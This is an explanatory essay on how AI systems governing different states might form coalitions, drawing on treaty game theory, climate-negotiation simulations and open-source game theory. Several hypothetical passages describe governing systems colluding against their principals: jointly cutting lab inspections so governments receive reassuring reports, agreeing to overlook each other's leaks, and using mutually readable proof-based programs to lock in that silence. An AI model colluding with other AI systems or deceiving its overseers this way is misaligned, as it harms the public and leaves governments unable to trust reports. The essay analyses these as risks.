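# Coalitions among AI systems that govern for different states: how they might coordinate, and the risks of collusion and shared failure

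## AI systems that act for states, and how they could act together

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft rules, advise ministers and carry out administrative work. A *governing system* is an AI system that makes policy decisions for a state, either formally or in practice. It is an *agent*, a person or AI system that acts for someone else, called the *principal*. A governing system's principal is the state's government and, through it, the public. If several states came to rely on governing systems, the systems might form a *coalition*, a group of two or more agents that coordinate their choices and treat outsiders differently from members.

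Such a coalition could help states keep agreements they now break. It could also let the systems serve each other at the public's expense. Even without a coalition, states whose systems share a blind spot could all make the same mistake at once. Nobody has yet observed a coalition of governing systems.

### From adviser to unreviewed decision-maker

How much this coordination matters depends on how much authority each state gives its AI system. An adviser answers questions and drafts text, and an official decides. A delegate acts on its own within goals and limits set by officials, and somebody can inspect or reverse the result. At the far end of the scale, nobody reviews the system's decisions. A state can move toward this end without changing any laws. A minister who signs four hundred AI-drafted permits a day is deciding very little, even if the minister has the legal power to decide.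 This is why the definition above includes systems that settle policy only "in practice".

Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 article by a working group of government officials. The officials describe a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act, with a person "setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step". Such a system is a delegate in the sense just given. The technology is usually called *agentic AI*, which means several coordinated AI agents that break up a task and work at it for long periods with little supervision. The officials expect it to develop differently in each of their countries, but they agree that capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for keeping such systems safe. The views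 are their own, and the OECD has not adopted them.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the Cabinet approved a strategy for this in late November, along with FedAI, a platform through which government bodies can obtain and share AI tools. Seventeen outside partners have joined FedAI. The government wants to train 80,000 federal employees and to cut the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 government entities in Dubai.

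The federal project goes beyond service counters and forms. More than 100 federal officials attended an August workshop that opened its strategic track, which covers foresight, policy and government performance, the news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The 50 per cent figure is a target, and it does not show how many decisions will be made without human review, because a ministry could count a process as transformed whether the agent fills in the form or grants the licence. The plan to develop strategies in half the time may be more informative. Officials might save that time on drafting or on checking, and if they save it on checking, the government has moved towards the far end of the scale.

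Diella, Albania's AI minister, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the country's online services portal. The state's information agency built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama's government named it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and promised public tenders free of corruption. More than a year later, the procurement system that Diella is supposed to serve does not exist. In a November 2026 speech, published in the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on it was ready to start.

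He described a system that would do much more than a chatbot. Diella would assemble each firm's file from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would not have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wants AI in the procurement process by "next autumn", probably autumn 2027, according to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Kokonozi (2026) reports for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second assistant called Gjoni will soon join Diella. Procurement would still depend on the people who build the AI system and set its rules, and investigators are looking into the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according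 to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

Rama's statements in November 2026 differ on who will be in charge. He told a peace forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. In the procurement speech, by MIA's summary, he stressed that technology would support every link of the process while decision-making would remain human. Both statements can be true if an official signs at the end. But whoever writes the specification and scores the bids has often picked the winner by then, so the signature may have little effect. The Emirati official Huda Al Hashimi described her government's approach as "Human leads, AI enables", which ANI quotes from the August launch. That also leaves open how much a human must review, and for how long,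 to count as leading.

The Emirati and Albanian governments use AI to advise and to guide people through services, and they plan to give it tasks under a mandate. Neither has announced a system that decides policy without human review, and the announced plans do not involve one state's system bargaining with another's. FedAI connects bodies within a single government, and Diella handles one country's paperwork. Bargaining between states' systems may still happen out of public view, since states have good reasons to keep diplomatic and military tools secret. Because the announced plans offer no example of it, anyone studying the question must for now reason from other evidence.

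### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose ten states each have laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and a leak in one state can start an outbreak in all ten. Each state has put a governing AI system in charge of its laboratory safety rules. In the same month, all ten systems halve the number of inspections. An outside observer could explain this in at least three very different ways.

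Perhaps the ten governments told their systems to negotiate a common standard. The systems compared records, found that half the inspections were a waste of time, and moved the inspectors to more useful work. In this case, the states have formed a coalition *through* their systems. The governments know about it, and any of them can order its system to withdraw.

The systems may instead have formed a coalition against their principals. Suppose each of ten governments judges its system by how few safety breaches are found. A system could find fewer by inspecting less, but it would look negligent if the other nine kept inspecting as before. Each therefore has reason to cut inspections only if the others do too. If all ten agree to cut them, their governments will receive reassuring reports while more breaches go undetected.

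Or the systems had no agreement at all. Several of them run on the same underlying model (Diella depends on OpenAI's models, and Abu Dhabi also has a government programme with OpenAI), and the rest learned from much the same text. All ten misread the same study of leak rates in the same way. Each would have halved its inspections even without the other nine. This is convergence, and if the study was wrong, the result is *correlated failure*, meaning failures that occur together more often than independent failures would.

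The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting communication between the systems would end the negotiated standard and might break up the conspiracy, but it would not correct the shared misreading. Buying from different suppliers might help with the misreading but leave a negotiated standard in place. One way to tell the cases apart is to change one system's policy and watch the others. If they respond, something links them. Otherwise, convergence is the better explanation. The test is imperfect because two copies of one model might each reason that the other will choose as it does, and so act in concert without communicating.

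To tell whether AI systems are cooperating on behalf of their states or against them, an investigator also has to know what their governments authorised. Even that can mislead, because a government's interests can differ from its public's. For example, ten governments might use their systems to agree to hide laboratory accidents from their citizens. The systems would be following their instructions, but the people they are ultimately supposed to serve would be worse off.

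### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among AI agents into three kinds. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate where people do not want them to, such as in a market where firms are supposed to compete.

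All three could happen among the ten states. Miscoordination would occur if every system wanted early warning of a leak, but five sent alerts in a format the other five could not read. Conflict would occur if each system wanted strict rules abroad and cheaper ones at home, and all ten ended up with lax rules. Collusion would occur if each state asked its system to inspect a neighbour's laboratories, so that no state inspected its own, and two systems agreed to overlook each other's leaks. Those two systems would be cooperating, but they would defeat the purpose of the inspections. In politics, then, collusion is best understood as cooperation among agents that harms their principals or others whom the rules are meant to protect, whether or not a market is involved.

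If every governing system did exactly what its own state wanted, the systems would not conspire against the ten governments, but they would still carry on the conflicts between those states. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge.

The convergence story does not fit neatly under any of the three headings, because it does not depend on the agents' aims toward one another. Hammond and colleagues instead list "homogeneity and correlated failures" under network effects, one of seven risk factors that can lead to the three kinds of failure. They also say that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as help with cooperation. The taxonomy therefore has no category for a coalition that works as its principals hoped, and anyone weighing the risks of these coalitions against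 their benefits has to look to other work for the benefits.

### Why loyal agents can still end up worse off

The standard model of this kind of conflict is the *prisoner's dilemma*. It is named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. Suppose two of the ten states, A and B, can each choose strict or lax laboratory rules. A state that chooses strict rules makes an outbreak less likely, which gives every state, itself included, 2 points, but it also loses 3 points of its own. In each cell, the first number is State A's total and the second is State B's.

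| | State B: strict | State B: lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: strict** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **State A: lax** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −1 by being strict and 0 by being lax. Being lax is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both are lax and get 0, when they could each have had 1 if both were strict. Both being lax is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Both being strict is not an equilibrium, since either state would gain a point by switching to lax.

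With ten states, each still gains 1 point by turning lax, but they lose more if they all do. If all ten are strict, each gets 17 points (ten times 2, minus 3). A state that turns lax while the other nine stay strict gets 18, but if all ten turn lax, each gets nothing. These numbers stay the same when an AI system makes the choice, so a system that serves State A faithfully and expects to make this choice only once will pick lax rules.

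Both systems can have reason to stay strict if the states meet repeatedly. Suppose each system stays strict as long as the other has been strict, and becomes lax for good after any breach. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1 that also takes in the chance that there will be a next round. Staying strict forever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 2 now and nothing afterwards. Staying strict is at least as good as cheating when 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ ½. In that case, the prospect of future rounds is enough to sustain strictness without a court or police force.

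Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if each side can detect a breach and there is no last round that both can foresee. Both would cheat in a known last round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even when these conditions hold, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because permanent laxity is also an equilibrium. Punishment is harder to carry out in larger groups. If one of ten states cheats, the other nine lose 2 points each but still collect 15 a round, which they would have to give up to punish the cheater.

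AI systems could plausibly make treaty violations easier to notice. Systems that compare inspection data every week would limit a cheat to a week's gain, while an annual review might allow a year's. But weighing a short-term gain against future cooperation can also hold together a coalition nobody wants. If cooperating means keeping quiet about the other system's leaks, and each system's payoff is how well it scores with its own government, an honest report becomes a breach, and fear of losing future favours keeps both systems silent. Fast, reliable contact between governing systems would therefore make both treaties and conspiracies easier to maintain.

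### What there is to go on

There is no direct data on how often governing systems behave in these ways. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, so some of the most useful measurements were missing even for ordinary commercial agents. The available evidence is indirect and comes in several kinds, each with different weaknesses.

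Theory like that above can prove whether an agreement holds given certain payoffs and information, but not whether real states or AI systems have those payoffs. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises and markets. These experiments can show that a model can escalate or collude, but the stakes are imaginary and rewording the instructions may change the result. Other researchers measure how often different models give the same wrong answer. This is directly relevant to convergence, although results on test questions may not carry over to government decisions such as quarantine orders.

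Regulators have dealt with pricing software that seemed to keep rivals' prices in step, and faults in shared software have crossed borders. These cases had real stakes, but none of the programs involved was governing a country. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* come closest to the subject because they can include rival states' AI systems and have them strike a deal. A scenario describes a series of events in enough detail for a reader to find the least plausible step, but it gives no independent reason to think that events would unfold that way.

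## When an agreement among states holds without an enforcer

No world government exists to make states keep their word, so a treaty has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that no party gains by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett studied such treaties on cross-border pollution and concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when many countries share a resource, they do little better with a treaty than without one.

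In models of international environmental agreements, each country benefits from the production that causes its own emissions and is harmed by every country's emissions. Members of an agreement choose the emissions that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. The agreement has *internal stability* if no member would gain by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider would gain by joining. Both tests, which apply equally well to treaties and conspiracies, come from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

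### Ten states and a shared benefit

To see how the tests work, suppose ten identical states can each pay 3.5 for a disease-monitoring station that gives all ten states a benefit of 1 each. No state will pay on its own, since it would spend 3.5 to get 1. Coalition members also count the benefits to one another. With three members, a station is worth 3 to the group, less than it costs, so nobody pays. With four members it is worth 4, and all four pay.

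| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

If one of four members leaves, the other three stop contributing and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, so all four stay. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4 because the other four keep contributing. So a fifth member leaves, and for the same reason no outsider joins a group of four. In any coalition of five or more, a state that leaves saves 3.5 and loses a benefit of 1, which makes it 2.5 better off. Even an agreement among all ten states therefore fails, although it would give each of them 6.5.

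A coalition of four is the only stable one whose members contribute anything. A pact between two states is also stable, but only because it does nothing. With four members contributing, the ten states get 26 points in total, out of a possible 65. The example illustrates Barrett's problem of large numbers, because with a hundred states the stable coalition would still have four members, and the total would be 386 points out of a possible 9,650, or 4 per cent.

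In this example, a higher cost makes the stable coalition bigger but leaves less to gain from cooperation. If each station cost 8.5 points, nine states would have to join before a station was worth its cost to them, and a coalition of nine would be stable. But full cooperation would then bring only 15 points in all, against 13.5 with nine members.

Grabisch and colleagues report that the early models usually produced coalitions of two or three countries. A 2006 paper by Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis put the limit at four for a common choice of cost and benefit functions, however many countries there are. Differences between countries can produce larger coalitions, but in a 2013 model these depended on members that contributed little to the common good.

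### What the others do when one state leaves

These results depend on the assumption that when one member leaves, the others stay and adjust their policies. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that the whole coalition would break up. A state that left the group of ten would then get 0 instead of 9, so all ten would stay.

One approach uses the *core*, the set of ways to divide a total gain so that no group of players could do better by breaking away. Suppose the ten states share their 65 points equally, at 6.5 each. If nine of them broke away and the tenth paid nothing, the nine would get only 5.5 each, and smaller groups would do worse. The equal division is therefore in the core. But it depends on the threat that if one state leaves, the other nine will disband. That threat is hard to believe because the nine would get 5.5 each by carrying on and nothing by disbanding,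 and a state thinking of leaving can work this out.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis made the intermediate assumption that each state looks several moves ahead. In the ten-state example, a member of a coalition of eight gets 4.5. If it left, the remaining seven would get 3.5 each, and each of them would rather be outside a coalition of four, where it would get 4. Members would keep leaving until four remained. The first state to leave would then have 4 instead of 4.5, so it stays. The coalition holds at eight members instead of four, with the same costs and benefits, only because every state expects the others to think ahead as well. Governing systems might be better at this than ministries. Even so, they would not form a coalition of all ten, because a state that left could expect the coalition to settle at eight members and to get 8 as an outsider.

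### Penalties, side payments and repeated play

A penalty on outsiders directly reduces what a state gains by leaving a coalition. In the ten-state example, a state always gains 2.5 by leaving a coalition of five or more, so a penalty of 3 on every outsider would make all ten want to belong. William Nordhaus used this principle to propose a *climate club*, whose members cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he found that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, while small trade penalties could support a large coalition. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes taxing exports to non-members as well as imports from them.

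Somebody still has to impose the penalty, and a tariff also hurts consumers in the country that sets it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must make countries both join and comply, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the problem into separate, linked agreements. Because countries differ, they must also choose between a small club that makes deep cuts and a larger club with a lower carbon tax, a trade-off Bourany (2025) describes in *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*.

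Side payments alone cannot hold together a coalition of identical states, even though they look cheaper than penalties. Five members have 7.5 points to share, but each would get 4 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 20. Payments work better if some members can bind themselves to stay. Four committed states could pay each of the other six 2.5 to join, which exactly covers what a state loses by paying for a station. The four would then get 2.75 each instead of 0.5. This commitment is difficult because any one of the four would do better as an outsider if the other three kept the scheme going.

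Repeated play can deter cheating here, as it did with the laboratory rules. But the victims of a breach would again have to give up their own gains to punish it, so they would be tempted to forgive. Barrett's second model therefore allows only *renegotiation-proof* agreements, in which the parties would not want to cancel a punishment once it was due. Under that restriction, repetition did not sustain large agreements either.

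Grabisch and colleagues found that a stable coalition can be larger when members lose something by leaving. They also describe a 2021 model by Larry Karp and Hiroaki Sakamoto in which an effective agreement can emerge among countries that cannot make long-term commitments but can discuss what would follow if they reopened negotiations. Communication may therefore help even without binding promises, if it changes what states expect to happen after a breach.

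### Coalitions that gain from outsiders

In the ten-state example, outsiders benefit from the coalition, and the members complain that outsiders benefit too much. Other coalitions gain at outsiders' expense. Suppose three states divide a fund of 12 points by majority vote, so any two of them can take it all. For a division to be in the core, every pair must get at least 12 points between them, because otherwise that pair would break away. Adding up the three pairs counts each state twice, so the three states together would need at least 18 points. There are only 12, so the core is empty. Whatever division they choose, some pair can do better by shutting out the third state.

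A club's penalties can also leave a member worse off than if the club did not exist. Suppose one of the ten states gains only 0.2 from each station instead of 1, perhaps because it is remote and few diseases reach it. With a penalty of 4 on outsiders, it gets −2.2 outside the club and −1.5 inside, so it joins. Without the club, it would have had 0. The agreement is internally stable and every state chose to join, yet one state bears a loss that benefits the others. A treaty negotiated by governing systems could have the same flaw even if each system had loyally chosen the best option available to its state.

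The core is defined only in terms of the players' interests. If the players are ten governing systems, an arrangement can satisfy all ten and still harm an eleventh state or the citizens they govern.

### Learning agents that negotiate over the climate

Researchers have tested such agreements with software agents that learn by trial and error. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate in which a neural network decides for each fictitious region. Each network learns to maximise its own region's long-run welfare, measured by consumption. At each step, which usually represents five years, the regions negotiate and then choose how much to save, trade and cut emissions.

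In one version, each region offers every other region a cut it promises to make and names the cut it wants in return. A region that accepts several offers must meet the highest promise among them. The simulated world warmed less with these negotiations than without them. But the basic program makes agreements binding by removing any choice that would break them. Zhang and colleagues call this less realistic than letting regions see and punish violations. Making agreements binding this way also removes the temptation to cheat, which is the hard part of Barrett's problem.

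Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, added a climate club with tariffs on regions that cut emissions less. Warming over a century was 2.09°C with the club and 4.43°C with no negotiations. In a variant where regions could break their promises, warming was 3.20°C, which means almost half of the club's benefit was lost.

Wozny and colleagues report that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect the agents' rewards as expected, so it is hard to tell how much the tariffs contributed. They had not tested whether the club would survive if large members left. Regions with less capital and less advanced technology tended to pay more for emission cuts, which matches the worry about clubs that make poorer members pay.

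In a later paper with the same title, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported that both the paired offers and the club substantially reduced warming with a minor loss of production. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the club as self-sustaining in the settings tested, but adds that Zhang and colleagues take no position on what kind of equilibrium the agents reach. The result therefore does not prove that no region could gain by leaving.

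In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) tested agreements that agents were free to break. Four identical agents made and answered offers every year for 70 simulated years, and negotiating cost them nothing. The researchers then varied the penalty for breaking a promise. The costs below combine climate damage with spending on climate policy, and each range covers three training runs.

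| Penalty for a broken promise | Total cost to the four agents | Highest average cut accepted (1 = full effort) | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.15 to 89.50 | not reported | not reported |
| Low | 85.10 to 85.86 | 0.68 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | 85.25 to 85.57 | 0.83 | none |
| High | 85.71 to 88.53 | 0.32 | none |

A fixed policy of equal effort by all four agents cost 87.12. Without penalties the agents did worse because, as in Barrett's model, an agent that cut its effort when all were contributing equally slightly lowered its own costs and raised everyone else's. A moderate penalty largely solved the problem, but a high one made agents reluctant to promise much.

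This study is the most direct evidence here on bargaining that takes little effort, and it suggests that such bargaining does little on its own. But the study is small, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The simulation imposed the penalties automatically, which no real body could do to sovereign states. Its agents were small networks trained for a single game, unlike the language models discussed later, which try to build coalitions.

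### Restraint between the United States and China

The same reasoning applies to a treaty on AI itself. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and security site Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable systems, is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether restraint is rational for both depends on the payoffs.

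Suppose each country gets 5 if both hold back. If one races ahead alone, it wins 10 and the other loses 5, unless the race ends in a disaster that costs each of them 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The average payoffs then depend on the risk of disaster. (These numbers are an illustration, not estimates.)

| Risk of disaster | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
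|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, whether one races or both | 7 | 5 | 0.25 | −6.5 |
| 20%, whether one races or both | 4 | 5 | −2 | −8 |
| 20% if one races, 50% if both do | 4 | 5 | −8.75 | −8 |

At a 10 per cent risk this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whether or not the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a game of this type. In that game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

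At a 20 per cent risk, a country does better to hold back if the other country does too, and to race if it does not. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think that global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. With the numbers used here, a country should hold back only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that the other will. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained.

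In the last row alone, restraint is the best choice whatever the other country does, because a second racer adds so much danger that a country would rather lose the race than join it. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore correct without further conditions only if both governments believe they are in roughly this situation. If they believe they are in a stag hunt, they also need to trust each other, and if they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need a way to punish a breach.

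The second part of their argument is about confidence. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly maintain that companies' work on frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In a stag hunt, good verification could be enough to make an agreement hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other country is holding back only confirms that it is a good time to race, so inspectors would have to catch a breach early enough for the other side to respond. Repeated play may not help much, because if the winner gains a decisive lead, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

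Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes something like a climate club. He thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In the first row of the table, a penalty of more than 2 on a country that races alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. His point about second place also matters, because a country that expected only 2 from mutual restraint, not 5, would still rather race at a 20 per cent risk.

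Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the power that AI could give a state. The more power a government expects to gain, the greater the risk of disaster must be before restraint makes sense. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous frontier AI is and how much the winner would gain, and better bargaining cannot settle either question.

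### What faster bargaining would change

Governing AI systems could plausibly take over some of the routine work of diplomacy. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) draws on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and studies of climate conferences, and concludes that real agreements come from repeated talks in pairs and small groups. Ten states make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. AI systems could hold all of these talks at once and search for trades that no delegation has time to find, such as a fishing concession in return for an emissions cut. They could also help states settle on cooperation in a stag hunt, where every state does best if all cooperate but risks losing out if it cooperates alone.

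None of this removes the 2.5 points that a state gains by leaving the ten-state coalition. It also gives governments no reason to be honest about their costs, since exaggerating them may bring a larger side payment. Better monitoring would expose some cheats, but the agreement in the example fails even though everybody can already see who has paid.

Faster bargaining could make some agreements weaker. Slow diplomacy makes it harder to leave a treaty and negotiate another, which can hold a larger coalition together. It also makes threats of punishment more credible. If nine states need two years to agree on new terms with a cheat, the cheat faces at least two years of punishment, but it has little to fear if their AI systems can agree in an afternoon. To keep the threat credible, a system would have to commit in advance not to renegotiate, which may be possible for programs that can read one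 another's code.

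## Promises between AI systems that can inspect each other

States find it hard to punish a cheat when they would rather forgive. A computer program can avoid this problem because its programmers can write the punishment into the code and let the other side read it in advance. This creates a *conditional commitment*, a binding rule of the form "I will do this if you are bound to do that".

*Open-source game theory* studies what happens when players can make such commitments. In the laboratory example, states A and B would each submit a program instead of choosing strict or lax rules directly. Each program receives the other's text and then makes the choice. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

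### Programs that recognise a copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program chooses strict if the other program's text is identical to its own, and lax otherwise. If both states submit it, each gets 1 point. If B switches to any other program, A's program chooses lax, so B gets 0 at best. Neither state gains by switching, so both keep strict rules even without a court or a later round in which to retaliate.

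Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players can reach that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked against it (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

But these equilibria are very fragile, because two programs that differ even slightly will fail to cooperate. If two states' programmers used the same program but added comments in different languages, both states would end up with lax laboratories.

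### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however that program's code is written. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Their analysis gave the programs unlimited computing resources. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs with limited resources. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

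When two of these programs meet, both choose strict rules, provided the limit on proof length is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent said that both would choose lax rules. That answer seems right because A's program needs a proof that B's will be strict, but B's will be strict only if it finds a proof that A's will be, which depends on B's again, and so on. No proof of limited length could contain an endless chain, so both searches seem bound to fail.

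The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* applies to any proof system strong enough for basic arithmetic. If the system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs will be strict". If it has a short enough proof, both programs find the proof and choose strict rules, which makes the statement true. This if-then claim can be proved from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both programs find it.

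Löb's argument avoids the endless chain by using a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, both programs will be strict."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof that both programs will be strict.
2. Both programs are looking for exactly that proof. They find it and choose strict rules.
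3. So if L has a proof, both programs will be strict. But this is just what L states, which means that steps 1 and 2 are a proof of L.
4. Since L has a proof, both programs will be strict.

Checking every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long. But Critch and colleagues point out that if the states sent the proof along with the programs, and each program checked that proof first, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

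The same logic can produce mutual defection. A second program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other because the statement that makes itself true is now "both programs will defect", even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

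Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake about a third program, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They proved that it defects against every program. If it defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true in logic because the "if" part is false. The rule sounds like reasonable self-defence, and Critch and colleagues, who are specialists in the field, had expected the program to cooperate with one that always cooperates. A treaty clause written this way would wreck any agreement that contained it.

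### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that usually runs the other program and copies its choice, but with a small probability cooperates without running it. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs go through an average of 19 nested runs before one cooperates without starting another, and each run above it then copies that choice. This works even when nobody can prove anything about the other program.

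With ten players, each run could start nine more, and the number of runs would usually keep growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same stream of random numbers, which limits how deeply the runs can nest. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. States that relied on simulation might therefore need a source of random numbers they all trusted.

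### Ten states and one program

In the example of the ten monitoring stations, an agreement among all ten states failed because a state that left got 9 points instead of 6.5 while the others kept paying. Suppose instead that each state submits a program that pays only if all ten have submitted the same program. A state that switches to another program stops the other nine from paying and gets 0 at best, so all ten keep the program and get 6.5 each. The threat to stop paying was hard to believe when governments made it, but the programs would carry it out because they contain no instruction to do anything else.

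Programs that search for proofs would also work. Each would pay if it could prove that the other nine will pay, and Löb's theorem, applied to the statement "all ten will pay", implies that they all would. The ten states could write these programs separately.

Universal refusal is also an equilibrium. If nine states submit programs that never pay, the tenth gets 0 whether it submits a conditional program or one that also never pays, so it cannot change the outcome alone.

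There are many equilibria in between, because any group of four or more states can submit programs that pay only if every member of the group has submitted one. The ten states can form 848 such groups, and each is stable. An outsider still does better than the members, so every state would like the other nine to commit first. Programs that can read one another make full cooperation possible, but the states still have to agree on who pays.

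The agreement can also be a bad one. When three states divided a fund of 12 points by majority vote, the state left out could always break up the other two by offering one of them more. If those two submit programs that each vote for a 6–6 split as long as the other does the same, and neither can withdraw its program, then neither can accept a better offer from the third state.

The same mechanism can harm the public. Suppose the two governing systems that overlook leaks in each other's laboratories each submit a program that keeps quiet if it can prove that the other will keep quiet. Löb's theorem then shows that both will keep quiet, by the same argument as for strict rules. If each system can see the other's code, they no longer need repeated encounters to enforce the bargain.

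### How much the programs need to see

A governing system might learn only part of how another one works. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving a program a list of probabilities for which program it faces, instead of the other program's text. Each program also has a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that it faces a program with which it would cooperate. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the list removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

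The model's eight programs include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, DUPOC, CUPOD and several that simulate their opponents. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

Under full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups, in which both players always cooperated, cooperated 61 per cent of the time, or never cooperated. To see which would emerge, the researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs and let any program that earned more than the average become more common. All 1,000 mixtures ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside two programs that were more trusting than it was.

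They then varied the transparency in two ways, making it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
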